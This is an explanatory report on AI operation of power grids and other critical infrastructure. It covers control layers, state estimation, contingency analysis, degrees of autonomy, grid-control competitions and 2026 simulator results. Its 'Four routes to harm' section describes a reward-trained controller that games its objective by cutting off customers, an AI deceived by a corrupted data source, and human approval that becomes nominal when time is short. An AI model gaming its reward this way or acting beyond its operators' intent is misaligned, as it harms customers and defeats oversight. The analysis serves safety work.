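# AI Operation of Critical Infrastructure: Required Capabilities and Routes to Harm

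## How power grids and other infrastructure are controlled

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, gas, transport and communications. Computers already do much of the work of running them. Sensors report voltages, pressures and flows, small controllers adjust valves and switches, and people in control rooms monitor the whole system and step in when a decision needs judgement. AI operation of critical infrastructure means handing some or all of that control-room work to an AI system. The capabilities the AI system would need, and the damage it could do, depend on which part of the work it takes over. The power grid is a good main example because its operators have so little time to correct an error.

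Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The US standards agency NIST describes how the two differ in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Staff can restart a frozen office server, but restarting a controller during water treatment may be unacceptable because the process continues while the controller is down. Owners plan OT outages days or weeks ahead and test every software change before installing it. The equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT. OT operators put human safety first and the process second, whereas office IT staff put data first. OT used to run on isolated networks with specialised hardware. Owners have since linked it to business networks and adopted ordinary operating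 systems, which allows remote access but leaves OT much less isolated.

### From a substation to the control room and back

A control room reads remote measurements and sends commands through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which includes sensors, field devices, communication links and a server. In a power grid, for example, a sensor at a substation measures the current in a high-voltage line, and a field device collects the reading. This device may be a remote terminal unit, which gathers measurements and passes on commands, or a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or switches. The reading then travels by cable, radio or satellite to the server in the control centre.

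The server polls the field devices in turn, typically every two to six seconds, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Because the devices are polled in turn, the operator's screen combines readings from slightly different moments. NERC considers this combined picture good enough for balancing supply and demand.

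If the reading passes a preset limit, the software raises an alarm, and the operator has to find a remedy. The operator can't simply turn down the current on a single line, because current divides among all the paths open to it, with more flowing along paths that have less impedance (opposition to alternating current). The main remedy is therefore to change the output of selected generators, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official investigation of the 2003 blackout. Operators can also change the paths themselves by opening or closing circuit breakers, which are switches built to interrupt heavy currents.

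To open a breaker, an operator selects it on the screen and confirms. The server sends the command to the field device at the substation, which triggers the breaker's mechanism to separate the contacts. The next polls return the breaker's new position and the new flows on the neighbouring lines, which have picked up the load. The breaker would respond in the same way to a command from a person at the console, an AI system with the same access, or an intruder using that person's account.

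### Layers of control, from milliseconds to days

A grid stores very little energy compared with what it carries, so generation has to match demand at every moment. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 cycles per second in North America. Too little generation slows every generator on the network, and too much speeds them up. Several layers of control keep the balance and protect the equipment, and they differ mainly in how quickly they act.

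| Layer | Timescale | What acts | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds to seconds | Relays that open breakers or cut off blocks of customers | Choose the settings in advance |
| Automatic frequency control | Seconds to minutes | Governors on generators, then central balancing software | Watch, and adjust by hand |
| Operator decisions | Minutes to an hour or so | Control-room staff, who change generation, switch lines and call on reserves | Decide |
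| Scheduling | Hours to days ahead, and longer | Planners, with forecasts and simulation software | Decide, with computer help |

A protection system is independent equipment that automatically disconnects or shuts down plant when a limit is passed, whatever the operator commands. It has to be automatic because, as the Task Force notes, instability can develop within a few cycles, and one cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second. Relays therefore act on local measurements and fixed settings. Some disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls too low, so that the grid can keep supplying the rest.

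When a grid suddenly loses a large generator, which NERC describes as a daily event, its frequency falls. For the first few seconds, the spinning mass of the remaining machines gives up energy and slows the fall. Governors, which work much like cruise control in a car, sense the lower speed and raise the output of their generators. This stops the decline within about a minute but does not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Automatic generation control, which is software in the control centre, restores it over roughly one to ten minutes. Reserve plants then take over for as long as necessary.

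The central software calculates a quantity called the area control error. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock errors, it is

area control error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where *B*, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, expresses how much the area owes its neighbours in support when the frequency strays. NERC gives the example of an area that has agreed to import 300 megawatts and is in fact importing 310, with *B* at −50 and the frequency at 60.01. The first part comes to −10 megawatts and the second adds 5, so the error is −5, and the area is generating 5 megawatts too little. The software sends signals to generators to correct such errors. This is arithmetic, repeated at least every six seconds, and involves no machine learning at all.

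Machines took over the fast layers of control long ago. People still make the slower decisions, such as which remedy to choose for an overloaded line, when to call on reserves, whether to cut off customers deliberately, how to restart after a blackout, and which plants to have ready tomorrow. Software helps, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of European grid and rail operators, reports that engineers dealing with a congested line still rely largely on experience and on trying out options in a simulator. The rules assume that people are present. *Aggregation of Control* (Georgoulis, 2026), presented to Texas utilities, defines a control centre as a facility "hosting operating personnel" who monitor and control the grid in real time. The work is also getting harder. A NERC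 white paper quoted by the American Public Power Association lists excess solar power, electric vehicles and data centres among the new strains, and gives the growing demands on operators' attention and reasoning as a reason many in the industry are considering AI.

### The N-1 rule and cascades

Much of what operators do in those minutes is prepare for failures that have not happened yet. The N-1 rule requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. For example, two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts in an emergency, might together feed a town drawing 120. Each line carries 60, well within its limit. But if one fails, the other has to carry all 120 and overloads, so the grid already breaks the rule even though every reading on the operator's screen is in range. The operator has to cut the total to 100 or find another path for the excess.

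After a real failure, operators must plan for a new worst case because the grid is weaker. Under the NERC policy in force in 2003, they had to restore the system to a state where it could survive the next failure as soon as practical, and within 30 minutes at most. Operators in some areas hold themselves to a stricter standard and prepare for two simultaneous losses, for instance where one lightning strike could disable two lines on the same tower.

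When the margin is gone, one failure can overload or disconnect the next component, starting a chain of failures called a cascade. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) defines a cascade as an uncontrolled series of losses that can start from an incident at any location. When a power line disconnects, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which heat up, expand and sag towards the trees. If one sags too close, current jumps to the tree, relays disconnect that line too, and the remaining lines carry still more power. This can happen even when every relay operates according to its settings. The 2003 blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days.

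### Water works and nuclear plants

Other infrastructure also combines fast local control with slower human supervision. In a water treatment plant, a sensor measures a property of the water, a PLC compares it with a target value called a set point, and a pump or valve corrects any difference. Operators mostly change set points and respond to alarms. Pipes and pumping stations spread over a wide area use SCADA, as the grid does, while treatment plants and power stations more often use a distributed control system, which coordinates many local controllers on one site. Water stored in tanks gives operators more time to correct problems than grid operators have. A nuclear plant has the same control loops and a more elaborate protection layer, with its own sensors, logic and means of bringing the process to a safe state. NIST describes such safety systems as often independent of ordinary control,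 so that a fault in one does not disable the other. Some modern designs put both in a single device, which lets them share information but also creates a risk of common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems at once.

Manual fallback is the ability of staff to run the process by hand when automation is unavailable or they don't trust it. NIST recommends that operational technology (OT) be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and from there to manual operation. This works only if enough staff still know how to run the process by hand.

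### Three degrees of autonomy

How capable an AI system is and how much authority it holds are separate matters. A protective relay follows a crude rule, yet it can disconnect a city district without asking anyone. A very capable language model that can only write advice disconnects nothing. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of IT services, classifies systems by the strongest thing they do without a new human decision and disregards model size and fluency. That is a sensible way to sort infrastructure systems too. Three degrees matter here:

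- In decision support, the AI advises while a person issues every command.
- In supervised autonomy, the AI issues commands while a person watches and can intervene.
- In full autonomy, the AI issues commands with no person watching in real time.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes decision support in the form of real-time recommendations to operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe another example, GridOptions, a tool in a European control room that offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and lets them choose.

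Other authors classify these modes slightly differently. Leyli-abadi and colleagues include an intermediate mode in which a person and an AI work on the same task and keep each other informed. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish systems that need human approval for each important action from systems that a human can only override, and add a mode for crises, in which people set the goals and limits. They would leave split-second stabilisation to machines, allow supervised autonomy in steady operation, and require approval for restoring service after an outage, so one control room could use all of these modes at once. They argue that people should stay in charge during crises because AI does worst in situations unlike its training data. They concede that people's judgement also worsens under stress, which makes their argument a stronger case for dividing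 the work between people and AI than for relying on people alone.

The labels can overstate how much control people have. A person using a decision-support system is formally in charge, but in practice adds little if they have ten seconds to approve a recommendation and no independent way to check it. Supervised autonomy has a similar weakness, since a supervisor can stop a harmful command only if there is time to notice it.

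### Two kinds of AI controller

Most proposals for AI operators involve one of two technologies. The first, reinforcement learning, trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. At each step the controller reads the state of the simulated grid, such as line loadings and breaker positions, picks an action and receives a reward. The reward might be reduced for overloaded lines and reduced further for a blackout. Over many simulated days, the controller shifts towards the actions that earn the highest total. An example is HADREC, a system for real-time emergency grid control listed by PNNL, a US national laboratory. A trained controller can respond very quickly, but it can use only the measurements and actions its designers gave it, so it can't take account of a phone call from a repair crew.

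An LLM agent is a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that plans and acts in steps by calling software tools. It could read an alarm log and a maintenance notice, run a grid simulator to compare remedies, and then write a switching plan or, with the right access, carry one out. NREL, another US national laboratory, has named a language model for the electric grid eGridGPT. Language models can handle a wide range of tasks, as the human layers of grid control require. They are slow compared with a relay, and they can give different answers to the same question because developers usually build some randomness into the output. In their joint guidance on AI in OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, place predictive machine-learning models in the layers close to the equipment and language models mostly in the business networks above them.

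An LLM agent might also call a reinforcement-learning controller as one of its tools, with conventional software checking the result against the N-1 rule. The combined system could have any of the three degrees of autonomy.

### Four routes to harm

If an AI system issued or recommended the operator's command to open a breaker, it could cause a blackout in four ways.

1. The AI makes a mistake. It misjudges the situation and opens the wrong breaker, or leaves an overloaded line alone when it should have acted. Sharma and Pursiainen speak of errors of commission and omission.
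2. The AI is deceived or tampered with. Someone falsifies the information it relies on, or alters the model itself. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, imagine a grid assistant that draws on a corrupted source and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, which a hurried operator accepts.
3. The AI is misaligned: it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. A controller that loses points only for overloaded lines might learn to cut off customers, since a line that serves nobody is never overloaded.
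4. People use AI to do harm. They may be intruders who use it to break into a control system, or they may be the people lawfully in charge, such as a utility's managers or a government, who order an obedient AI operator to cut off a town.

Real cases may fit more than one heading. An intruder may use one AI system to deceive another, and a misaligned action can look like a mistake from the outside. The distinction is still useful because no single barrier stops all four. A competent supervisor may catch a mistake but be fooled by the same false readings that fooled the AI. A protection system will disconnect an overheating line whatever caused the overload, but it is designed to protect equipment and may not react to a command that cuts off customers' power while keeping every line within safe limits. Making the AI more reliable does nothing to prevent harmful orders from those lawfully in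 charge, and could increase the danger, because carrying out such orders has until now required the cooperation of control-room staff.

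## What sensing, planning and actuation an AI operator would need

An AI system that took over control-room work would have to determine the grid's condition, choose actions that keep the grid within its limits, and get those actions carried out. Most of the engineering behind this predates modern AI and applies to any operator, human or not.

### State estimation

Even a small or mid-sized transmission company collects thousands of measurements every few seconds, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024), a review of control-room practice. The measurements contain small errors, come from slightly different moments and don't cover the whole network. A calculation called state estimation turns them into one consistent picture.

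The "state" is the size and phase angle of the voltage at every bus. A bus is a junction where lines, generators and loads meet, and the phase angle is how far the voltage wave there is ahead of or behind the wave elsewhere. With these values and a model of the network, software can calculate the flow on every line, including lines without meters.

In the mid-1960s, engineers tried to calculate a power grid's state directly from measured loads and generation. The calculation kept failing to reach an answer because errors made the measurements contradict each other. Anjan Bose describes this in the foreword to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (2024), and credits Fred Schweppe of MIT with the solution. Schweppe looked for the voltages that best fit all the measurements, without requiring an exact fit. This always produced an answer,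 and using more measurements than the calculation needed made the answer more accurate.

The standard method is weighted least squares. It chooses the state *x* that minimises

Σ *w*ᵢ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))²

where *z*ᵢ is reading number *i*, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is what that meter would show if the true state were *x*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight given to the reading. As *Spectral Initialization and Certification for Power System Angle Estimation* (2026) explains, reliable meters get large weights, unreliable ones get small weights, and a missing reading gets a weight of zero, which removes it from the sum.

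Suppose three equally good meters measure the same flow and read 100, 102 and 160 megawatts. The best fit is their average, about 121, which is far from all three readings. The 160 reading is furthest from that estimate, so the software discards it, repeats the calculation and gets 101. With only the first and third meters, the software would detect a conflict but could not identify the faulty meter, and with a single meter it could not detect an error at all. Real meters mostly measure different quantities, but the laws of physics link those quantities. For example, the power flowing into a bus has to equal the power flowing out.

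Grid software applies the same idea with formal statistical tests. *pandapower* (2017) describes an open-source program that first checks whether the readings as a whole disagree more than normal meter error would explain. If they do, it removes the reading with the largest error relative to its expected accuracy, and repeats both steps until the check passes or it has nothing left to remove. A failed check can also mean that the readings are right but the software's model of which lines are connected is wrong.

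A grid is observable when the measurements and the network model together determine a single state. Where meters are too sparse for this, operators fill the gaps with pseudo-measurements, such as a power plant's scheduled output or a forecast of local demand. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013) describes these as measurements with a large assumed error, so they get little weight wherever a real reading is available. But in a poorly metered area, the estimate is partly a forecast. An AI operator would need to know which parts of its estimate come from real readings, because a forecast based on normal days is least reliable when something unusual has happened.

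Newer sensors called phasor measurement units take fast readings with synchronised clocks, so the readings don't come from different moments. They can also serve as a backup to SCADA. But utilities have installed them at only some substations. *Linear State Estimator Deployment* (2022) reports how American Electric Power used a simpler form of state estimation to extend their coverage to neighbouring lines and substations.

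### When the estimate fails

Control rooms now depend heavily on the estimator. When it fails to produce a valid answer, operations "almost come to standstill", according to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati, and round-the-clock support teams start work after a single failed run. Bose adds that the algorithm makes up less than a tenth of the software, and that the practical difficulty is keeping the rest working.

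NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 failures of control-room systems that utilities reported, each lasting at least half an hour. The state estimator, or the contingency analysis that depends on it, failed in 103 of these cases. The median failure lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load. The number of reports fell each year, but the decline is weak evidence of better reliability because a new standard in 2019 led many utilities to stop reporting partial failures.

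These failures did little harm partly because operators had other sources of information. In one case from NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015), a state estimator was down for 37 minutes, which also stopped contingency analysis. The operators could still read SCADA measurements and send commands, and the regional coordinator, which oversees several utilities, was running its own estimator.

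State estimators often fail for reasons outside the calculation itself. NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018) describes several utilities that received accurate readings from neighbours whose networks had changed. The utilities' own models still showed the old layout, so the correct data looked impossible and the estimators stopped working. Staff traced the mismatch partly by telephoning the neighbours. In another case, the database in a backup data link was corrupted and its entries had shifted, so readings no longer matched the right equipment. When a utility switched to this link, hundreds of devices outside its network appeared to change position, according to *NERC Lessons Learned* (2020), a presentation by PJM, a large US grid operator. Restarting the backup system fixed the problem, but NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information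 from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) reports that investigators never found out how the corruption happened.

An AI operator would therefore need to recognise when its picture of the grid is wrong and find out why. *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2023), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, asks utilities how they tell a data problem from a model problem and when they stop relying on the estimator. Experienced operators use simple cross-checks. If a line shows zero flow, for instance, they ask whether its breaker is really open. An LLM agent could in principle make the same checks and contact a neighbouring control room, if it had the access and someone there would answer.

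### Limits and contingency analysis

Besides knowing the present state, the operator has to predict what an action or a failure would do. The basic tool is the power-flow calculation, which works out voltages and line flows from the generation, the demand and the connections between buses. The operator then compares the results with limits that keep lines and transformers from overheating and voltages within a set range. Other limits restrict the total flow across a region to prevent instability. Under the North American rules that Anderson and colleagues describe, operators usually have 15 minutes to correct a breach of one of these regional limits.

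Contingency analysis applies the N-1 rule. The software removes one line, transformer or generator from the model, solves the power flow again, records any breach of operating limits, and restores the component before moving to the next. It also tests credible double failures. NERC requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes, but most utilities run one every five minutes so that they have time to recover if the software fails. A single run in the western United States can cover more than 9,000 contingencies, which requires about 30 power flow calculations a second to finish in five minutes.

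In a training simulator example from Anderson and colleagues, one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two are each near 70% of their limit. An operator can estimate mentally that losing another would load the last line to 140% of its limit. The software calculates 134.8%, presumably because some of the power finds other routes. Either way, the operator has to act before a second line is lost. Mental estimates like this work well in familiar conditions but are much less reliable when the grid is in an unusual state.

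Sometimes the software can't find a solution for a contingency. This may mean that the voltage would collapse after that failure, or that the model contains a mistake. Operators treat the result as a possible collapse and usually call an engineer to find out which. An AI operator would need the engineer's knowledge or a way to consult one.

Even a successful run calculates only the grid's condition after the disturbance has settled, and assumes that the grid gets there safely. But losing a large generator can set off swings that disconnect others before the grid settles. The analysis also generally does not follow a cascade, because it keeps equipment in the model that would disconnect after the first failure. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, a review from the research institute of China Southern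 Power Grid, that power-flow results alone can't establish that a grid will remain stable after a disturbance. Separate stability programs simulate the swings, but they need more computing power and accurate models of how each machine responds, so control rooms use them less.

Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s. Anderson and colleagues found that, as of 2024, few if any had reached utility control rooms, mainly because the grid's layout keeps changing and a model trained on one set of layouts may not work on the next.

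### Too many switching combinations to try

When the analysis shows a problem, operators usually start with remedies that cost nothing, such as adjusting voltage controls or switching lines, although switching is the hardest remedy to plan. If these remedies don't work, operators change which power plants run, which costs money, and in an emergency they cut off customers.

Disconnecting a line can sometimes help the rest of the network. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) shows this with three buses joined in a triangle by lines that differ only in capacity. A cheap generator at the first bus and an expensive one at the second supply a load of 200 megawatts at the third. Two-thirds of the cheap generator's power takes the direct line to the load, and one-third goes through the second bus. The direct line can carry only 100 megawatts, so each generator has to supply half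 the load, at a total cost of $15,000 an hour. If the operator disconnects the direct line, the cheap generator can supply all 200 megawatts through the second bus, where the lines have enough capacity, for $10,000 an hour.

This saving leaves the load dependent on a single path, so it loses all its power if the last line on that path fails. An AI system that minimised cost without an N-1 constraint would choose this riskier arrangement. On a larger test grid of 118 buses, Han and colleagues found that opening five lines cut generation costs by 13% and opening 42 cut them by 18.7%, but they caution that disconnecting as many as 42 may compromise security.

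Each switch that can be open or closed doubles the number of combinations, so ten switches have 1,024 settings and forty have about a trillion. Substations add many more because operators can split a bus into two electrically separate parts and choose which lines, generators and loads connect to each. In the training environments of *RL2Grid* (2025), one substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. Han and colleagues cite a calculation that a standard test grid with just 14 buses has up to 390 billion possible layouts. About 330,000 of those remain under N-1 constraints, or fewer than one in a million.

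*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) presents software that tests tens of thousands of layouts a second on graphics processors. At 50,000 a second, checking every layout of the 14-bus grid would take about 90 days. Real transmission grids have thousands of nodes and tens of thousands of switching elements. The problem is also NP-hard, which means no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case. The order of switching matters too, because the grid has to stay safe after every step, and five steps can be done in 120 different orders.

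Planners therefore settle for a good answer from a shortened list. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) describes a way to find a small set of promising substation layouts that later methods could search. Westerbeck and colleagues first remove layouts that would leave part of the grid isolated after a single failure. Their program then randomly changes candidate layouts, keeps the better ones and repeats, using a simplified power-flow calculation for speed. A full calculation checks the best candidates before an operator sees them.

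The whole process takes less than 15 minutes. Operators in Germany typically spend about 45 minutes on the same task by hand, and those in Belgium aim for under 30. Planners at two European transmission companies were testing the software in May 2026. It does not check short circuits or stability after a disturbance, but people can use the remaining time for those checks. Reinforcement learning does most of the calculation in advance, during training, and works best in situations similar to those it trained on.

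### Why LLM agents call a solver

An LLM agent could decide which of these studies to run and explain the results, but the calculation is better left to a numerical solver, a program that refines an approximate solution to the power-flow equations until the errors are negligible. A solver gives the same answer every time for the same input and reports when it has failed to find one, whereas a language model generates its answer piece by piece and can produce a plausible number without having solved anything. This division would make sense even if the model were very good at mathematics, because solving thousands of equations 30 times a second does not require general reasoning.

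*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes such a system, built around a model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model may only choose from nine approved tools and fill in their inputs, such as the hour to study or the line to remove. A separate layer of ordinary software checks each request and passes it to the solver. The language model then writes its explanation with placeholders, and the software inserts the solver's numbers, so the operator never sees a figure that the language model made up. The paper cites earlier findings that models make arithmetic errors even when they have broken a problem down correctly, and that handing the final calculation to a program removes those errors.

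A solver does not check whether the problem it is given is the one the operator intended. In three of the Greek test runs, the operator's request named two lines but the language model proposed a study of only one, so the result would have been numerically correct but of little use. Meng and colleagues warn more generally that working code may solve a different problem from the one intended, for example because it leaves out a constraint. They add that writing the physical requirements into a prompt does not replace checking them numerically.

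Real grids also produce more output than a language model can usefully read. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how the French transmission company RTE gave LLM agents access to its grid simulator. The software filters out limits that the grid is not close to reaching and lets the agent request details when it needs them. It also saves the current grid model between steps so that the agent doesn't test a remedy on a version that lacks its earlier changes. In early trials on grids of realistic size, an agent completed an N-1 study, from loading the network to retrieving the filtered results. RTE's design requires an expert to approve important steps.

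### How fast the frequency falls

All this takes seconds at best and often minutes, which is too slow for the sudden loss of a large power plant. A standard textbook formula gives the rate at which the frequency starts to change:

df/dt = ΔP · f₀ / (2 · H · S)

Here ΔP is the sudden gap between generation and demand in megawatts, and f₀ is the normal frequency. S is the total rating of the generators running on the grid, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt. H is the inertia constant, which is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated output. The 2 appears because the energy of a spinning mass depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

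Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 30,000 MVA of generators and an H of 4 seconds loses 1,000 megawatts. The frequency starts to fall at

1,000 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30,000) ≈ 0.21 Hz per second

Without any response, the grid's frequency would fall by 1 Hz in about five seconds. On the continental European grid, relays start cutting off customers at about that frequency. On a real grid the fall slows before then, because governors respond and some motors draw less power as they slow.

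A SCADA polling cycle takes two to six seconds. At the initial rate, the frequency would fall by 0.4 to 1.25 Hz in that time, before a control-room operator had a complete set of new readings. The operator would then have to estimate the new state, choose an action and send a command. A faster AI model would shorten only part of this delay, so the fastest layer of control has to stay with dedicated automatic equipment that measures the frequency locally and acts without waiting for the control room.

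A small learned controller inside such a device could be fast enough, so the formula does not rule out machine learning there. The better argument for simple relays is that engineers can test them thoroughly and they keep working when the central computer, or the AI running on it, fails. An AI operator would contribute beforehand by keeping enough reserves ready and making sure the grid can withstand the loss of its largest generator.

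The time available also depends on the mix of power plants, because solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and have no spinning mass to slow a fall in frequency. If H fell to 2 seconds, the same loss would lower the frequency by 1 Hz in about 2.4 seconds. Batteries can compensate by reacting very quickly, and NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that they have improved frequency control in Texas and the western grid by stopping the fall closer to 60 Hz.

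### What a remote command can reach

Circuit breakers suit remote control well. According to Han and colleagues, they can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Much other equipment has no remote control, so a crew has to drive to the site and turn a crank. Anderson and colleagues report that operators carry out most control actions by telephoning field crews and other control centres, with instructions repeated back to avoid misunderstandings. An AI operator with access only to SCADA would therefore lack one of the main ways operators carry out control actions.

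| Task | What the control room can do | What people on site do |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a line or voltage equipment | Send a command, if the switch has remote control | Operate switches that have no remote control |
| Change a generator's output | Send a signal or an instruction | Keep the plant running and supplied with fuel |
| Cut off customers in an emergency | Open breakers remotely | Operate them locally if communications fail |
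| Deal with a damaged line or transformer | Isolate it and redirect power | Find the damage, bring spare parts and repair it |

Some high-voltage breakers, for example, contain an insulating gas and need heaters to maintain its pressure in severe cold. Below a critical pressure, the breaker may not be usable. PJM advises owners to inspect and maintain the heaters before winter. A remote operator can learn from a sensor that a heater has failed, but someone still has to go and repair it.

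Remote control also depends on the communication link. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* records a break that cut off SCADA to a group of remote substations for eleven and a half hours. NATF, a North American association of transmission companies, identified eleven capabilities that a utility needs when it loses SCADA. Voice communication with other organisations and with its own staff were the top two. Sending people to substations to act as a "Human Remote Terminal Unit" ranked seventh, ahead of state estimation and contingency analysis. An AI operator would still need these people, though it could direct them if it could reach them by phone or radio.

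In March 2026, Sharma and Pursiainen described drones, crawling robots and underwater vehicles that check transmission towers, pipelines, offshore wind farms and water systems for faults and collect data that helps owners predict when equipment will fail. Handling objects is harder. A person can easily turn a valve or pick something up, but a robot may have to do it on wet or uneven ground, with imperfect sensors and sometimes without GPS or a reliable radio link. The robots of 2025 and 2026 would therefore give an AI operator better sensing, but would do much less to replace repair crews.

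### Running for months without people

An AI operator could get through a few hours by redirecting power around a broken component, but over months the unrepaired failures would accumulate. For example, a grid with 1,000 important components, each of which fails on average once in 20 years, would lose about one a week. The N-1 rule prepares the grid for the next failure, but each failure that nobody repairs leaves the operator with fewer ways to restore the margin. Eventually it would have to cut off customers to keep the grid within its limits.

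Power plants break down far more often than that, even with full maintenance crews. NERC found that breakdowns made 9.2% of conventional generating capacity in North America unavailable in 2025, according to the trade news site Utility Dive. This forced outage rate had rarely exceeded 8% before. Coal plants were among the main causes of the increase, and most of the large ones are over 40 years old.

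The control system needs maintenance too. Of the 220 failures in NERC's review, 16 came from a loss of power supply, even though the control rooms, data centres and substations had backup supplies. NERC recommends testing the backup generators, batteries and power switches every month. Other failures involved broken firewalls and network devices, a lightning strike and a backup battery that ran out. The computers running the AI would be another possible source of failure, since they also need power, cooling and replacement parts.

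Keeping the network model accurate would be a less visible problem. Today field staff report damage and new equipment, and engineers update the model to match. Without these reports, the model would gradually stop matching the real grid, and an outdated model can stop the estimator even when every reading is correct. An AI operator would need robots or more sensors to inspect the network, and it would have to do the engineers' job of updating the model.

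Fuel and materials would set further limits. Hydroelectric, wind and solar plants need no fuel deliveries, and a nuclear reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings, so a grid that relied on them could operate longer than one that burned coal or gas. Water works would still need treatment chemicals. To replace human workers entirely, an AI operator would need machines that could repair lines and transformers in bad weather, and others to produce and deliver the fuel, chemicals and spare parts. Those supply chains need electricity, so a long blackout could stop the deliveries needed to end it. How long a grid would last without people depends on its condition at the start, its mix of power plants and the weather, and the failure records don't support a single figure.

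## How AI has performed on simulated grids and homes

Most of the evidence on whether AI can do control-room work comes from simulators. Reinforcement learning has the longer record because of a series of competitions that began in 2019. Tests of LLM agents are newer, and in most of them the agent ran studies for an engineer but did not control anything.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

The French transmission company RTE started Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a competition in which teams submit programs that control a simulated grid. The first round ran for six weeks from May 2019, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). That round used a standard test network with 14 buses. Further rounds followed every year until 2023, mostly on larger grids.

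RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. At each step, it gives the program the state of the grid, applies the program's action and calculates the new power flows. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it, which can start a cascade. The run ends as soon as any customers lose power.

Programs can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations or change the output of power plants. The 2020 round offered more than 70,000 switching actions. Programs can't act on the same equipment too often, and a line lost to a fault stays out for several hours. A program can test an action in the simulator before taking it, but it can't see future demand, weather or faults.

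*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the main 2020 round, in which more than 300 people took part. In the robustness track, an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, programs faced mixes of power plants that they had not trained on, with renewables supplying between 10% and about 30% of the power. Each program had to run 24 week-long scenarios and was scored against a program that does nothing, not against human operators. In each scenario, an immediate blackout scored −100, lasting as long as the do-nothing program scored 0, and completing the week scored 80. The last 20 points also required cutting operating costs, and no team earned any of them.

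A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks with scores of 59 and 51. The team used simple rules to cut the list of actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network to pick promising ones. Part of the training used an evolutionary method, which changes the network at random and keeps the better versions. The program tested the best candidates in the simulator before acting.

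Every program in the top ten of either track tested its actions this way. The leading teams also relied on plain rules, such as doing nothing while no line is near its limit and reconnecting disconnected lines as soon as possible. The runner-up in the adaptability track used no reinforcement learning. It simulated 200 well-chosen actions in a fixed order and scored 49, less than two points behind Baidu, so learning added little on that track beyond what simulation and good rules achieved.

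In the robustness track, there were nine scenarios out of 24 that no program finished. Almost all of them were in winter, when demand is higher and lines carry more power. In the adaptability track, there were seven scenarios that no program finished, all with renewables at 27% or 32%, and 32% was slightly outside the range the teams had trained on. Some of these scenarios may have had no solution, but nobody can check every possible sequence of actions to find out.

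The 2021 round also required programs to warn a human supervisor when they were heading for trouble. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that the two best programs kept the grid running in 16 of 24 scenarios. The 2023 grid had 30% renewables and storage, and the organisers also asked for low carbon emissions, according to Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024).

### Results from 2026

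Researchers have come close to solving the smallest grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested several kinds of agent on the 14-bus network in four-week scenarios. Without intervention, the grid ran for about three days on average. The best earlier type of reinforcement-learning agent kept it running for 91.8% of the four weeks, and an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, reached 98.4%. Both percentages are peak scores averaged over four training runs, so an agent taken from another point in training could do worse.

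The AlphaZero-style agent acts only when a line comes close to its limit. It then simulates many sequences of actions, up to 250 simulations per decision in the basic version, and chooses the action that leads to the longest survival. To decide which action to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

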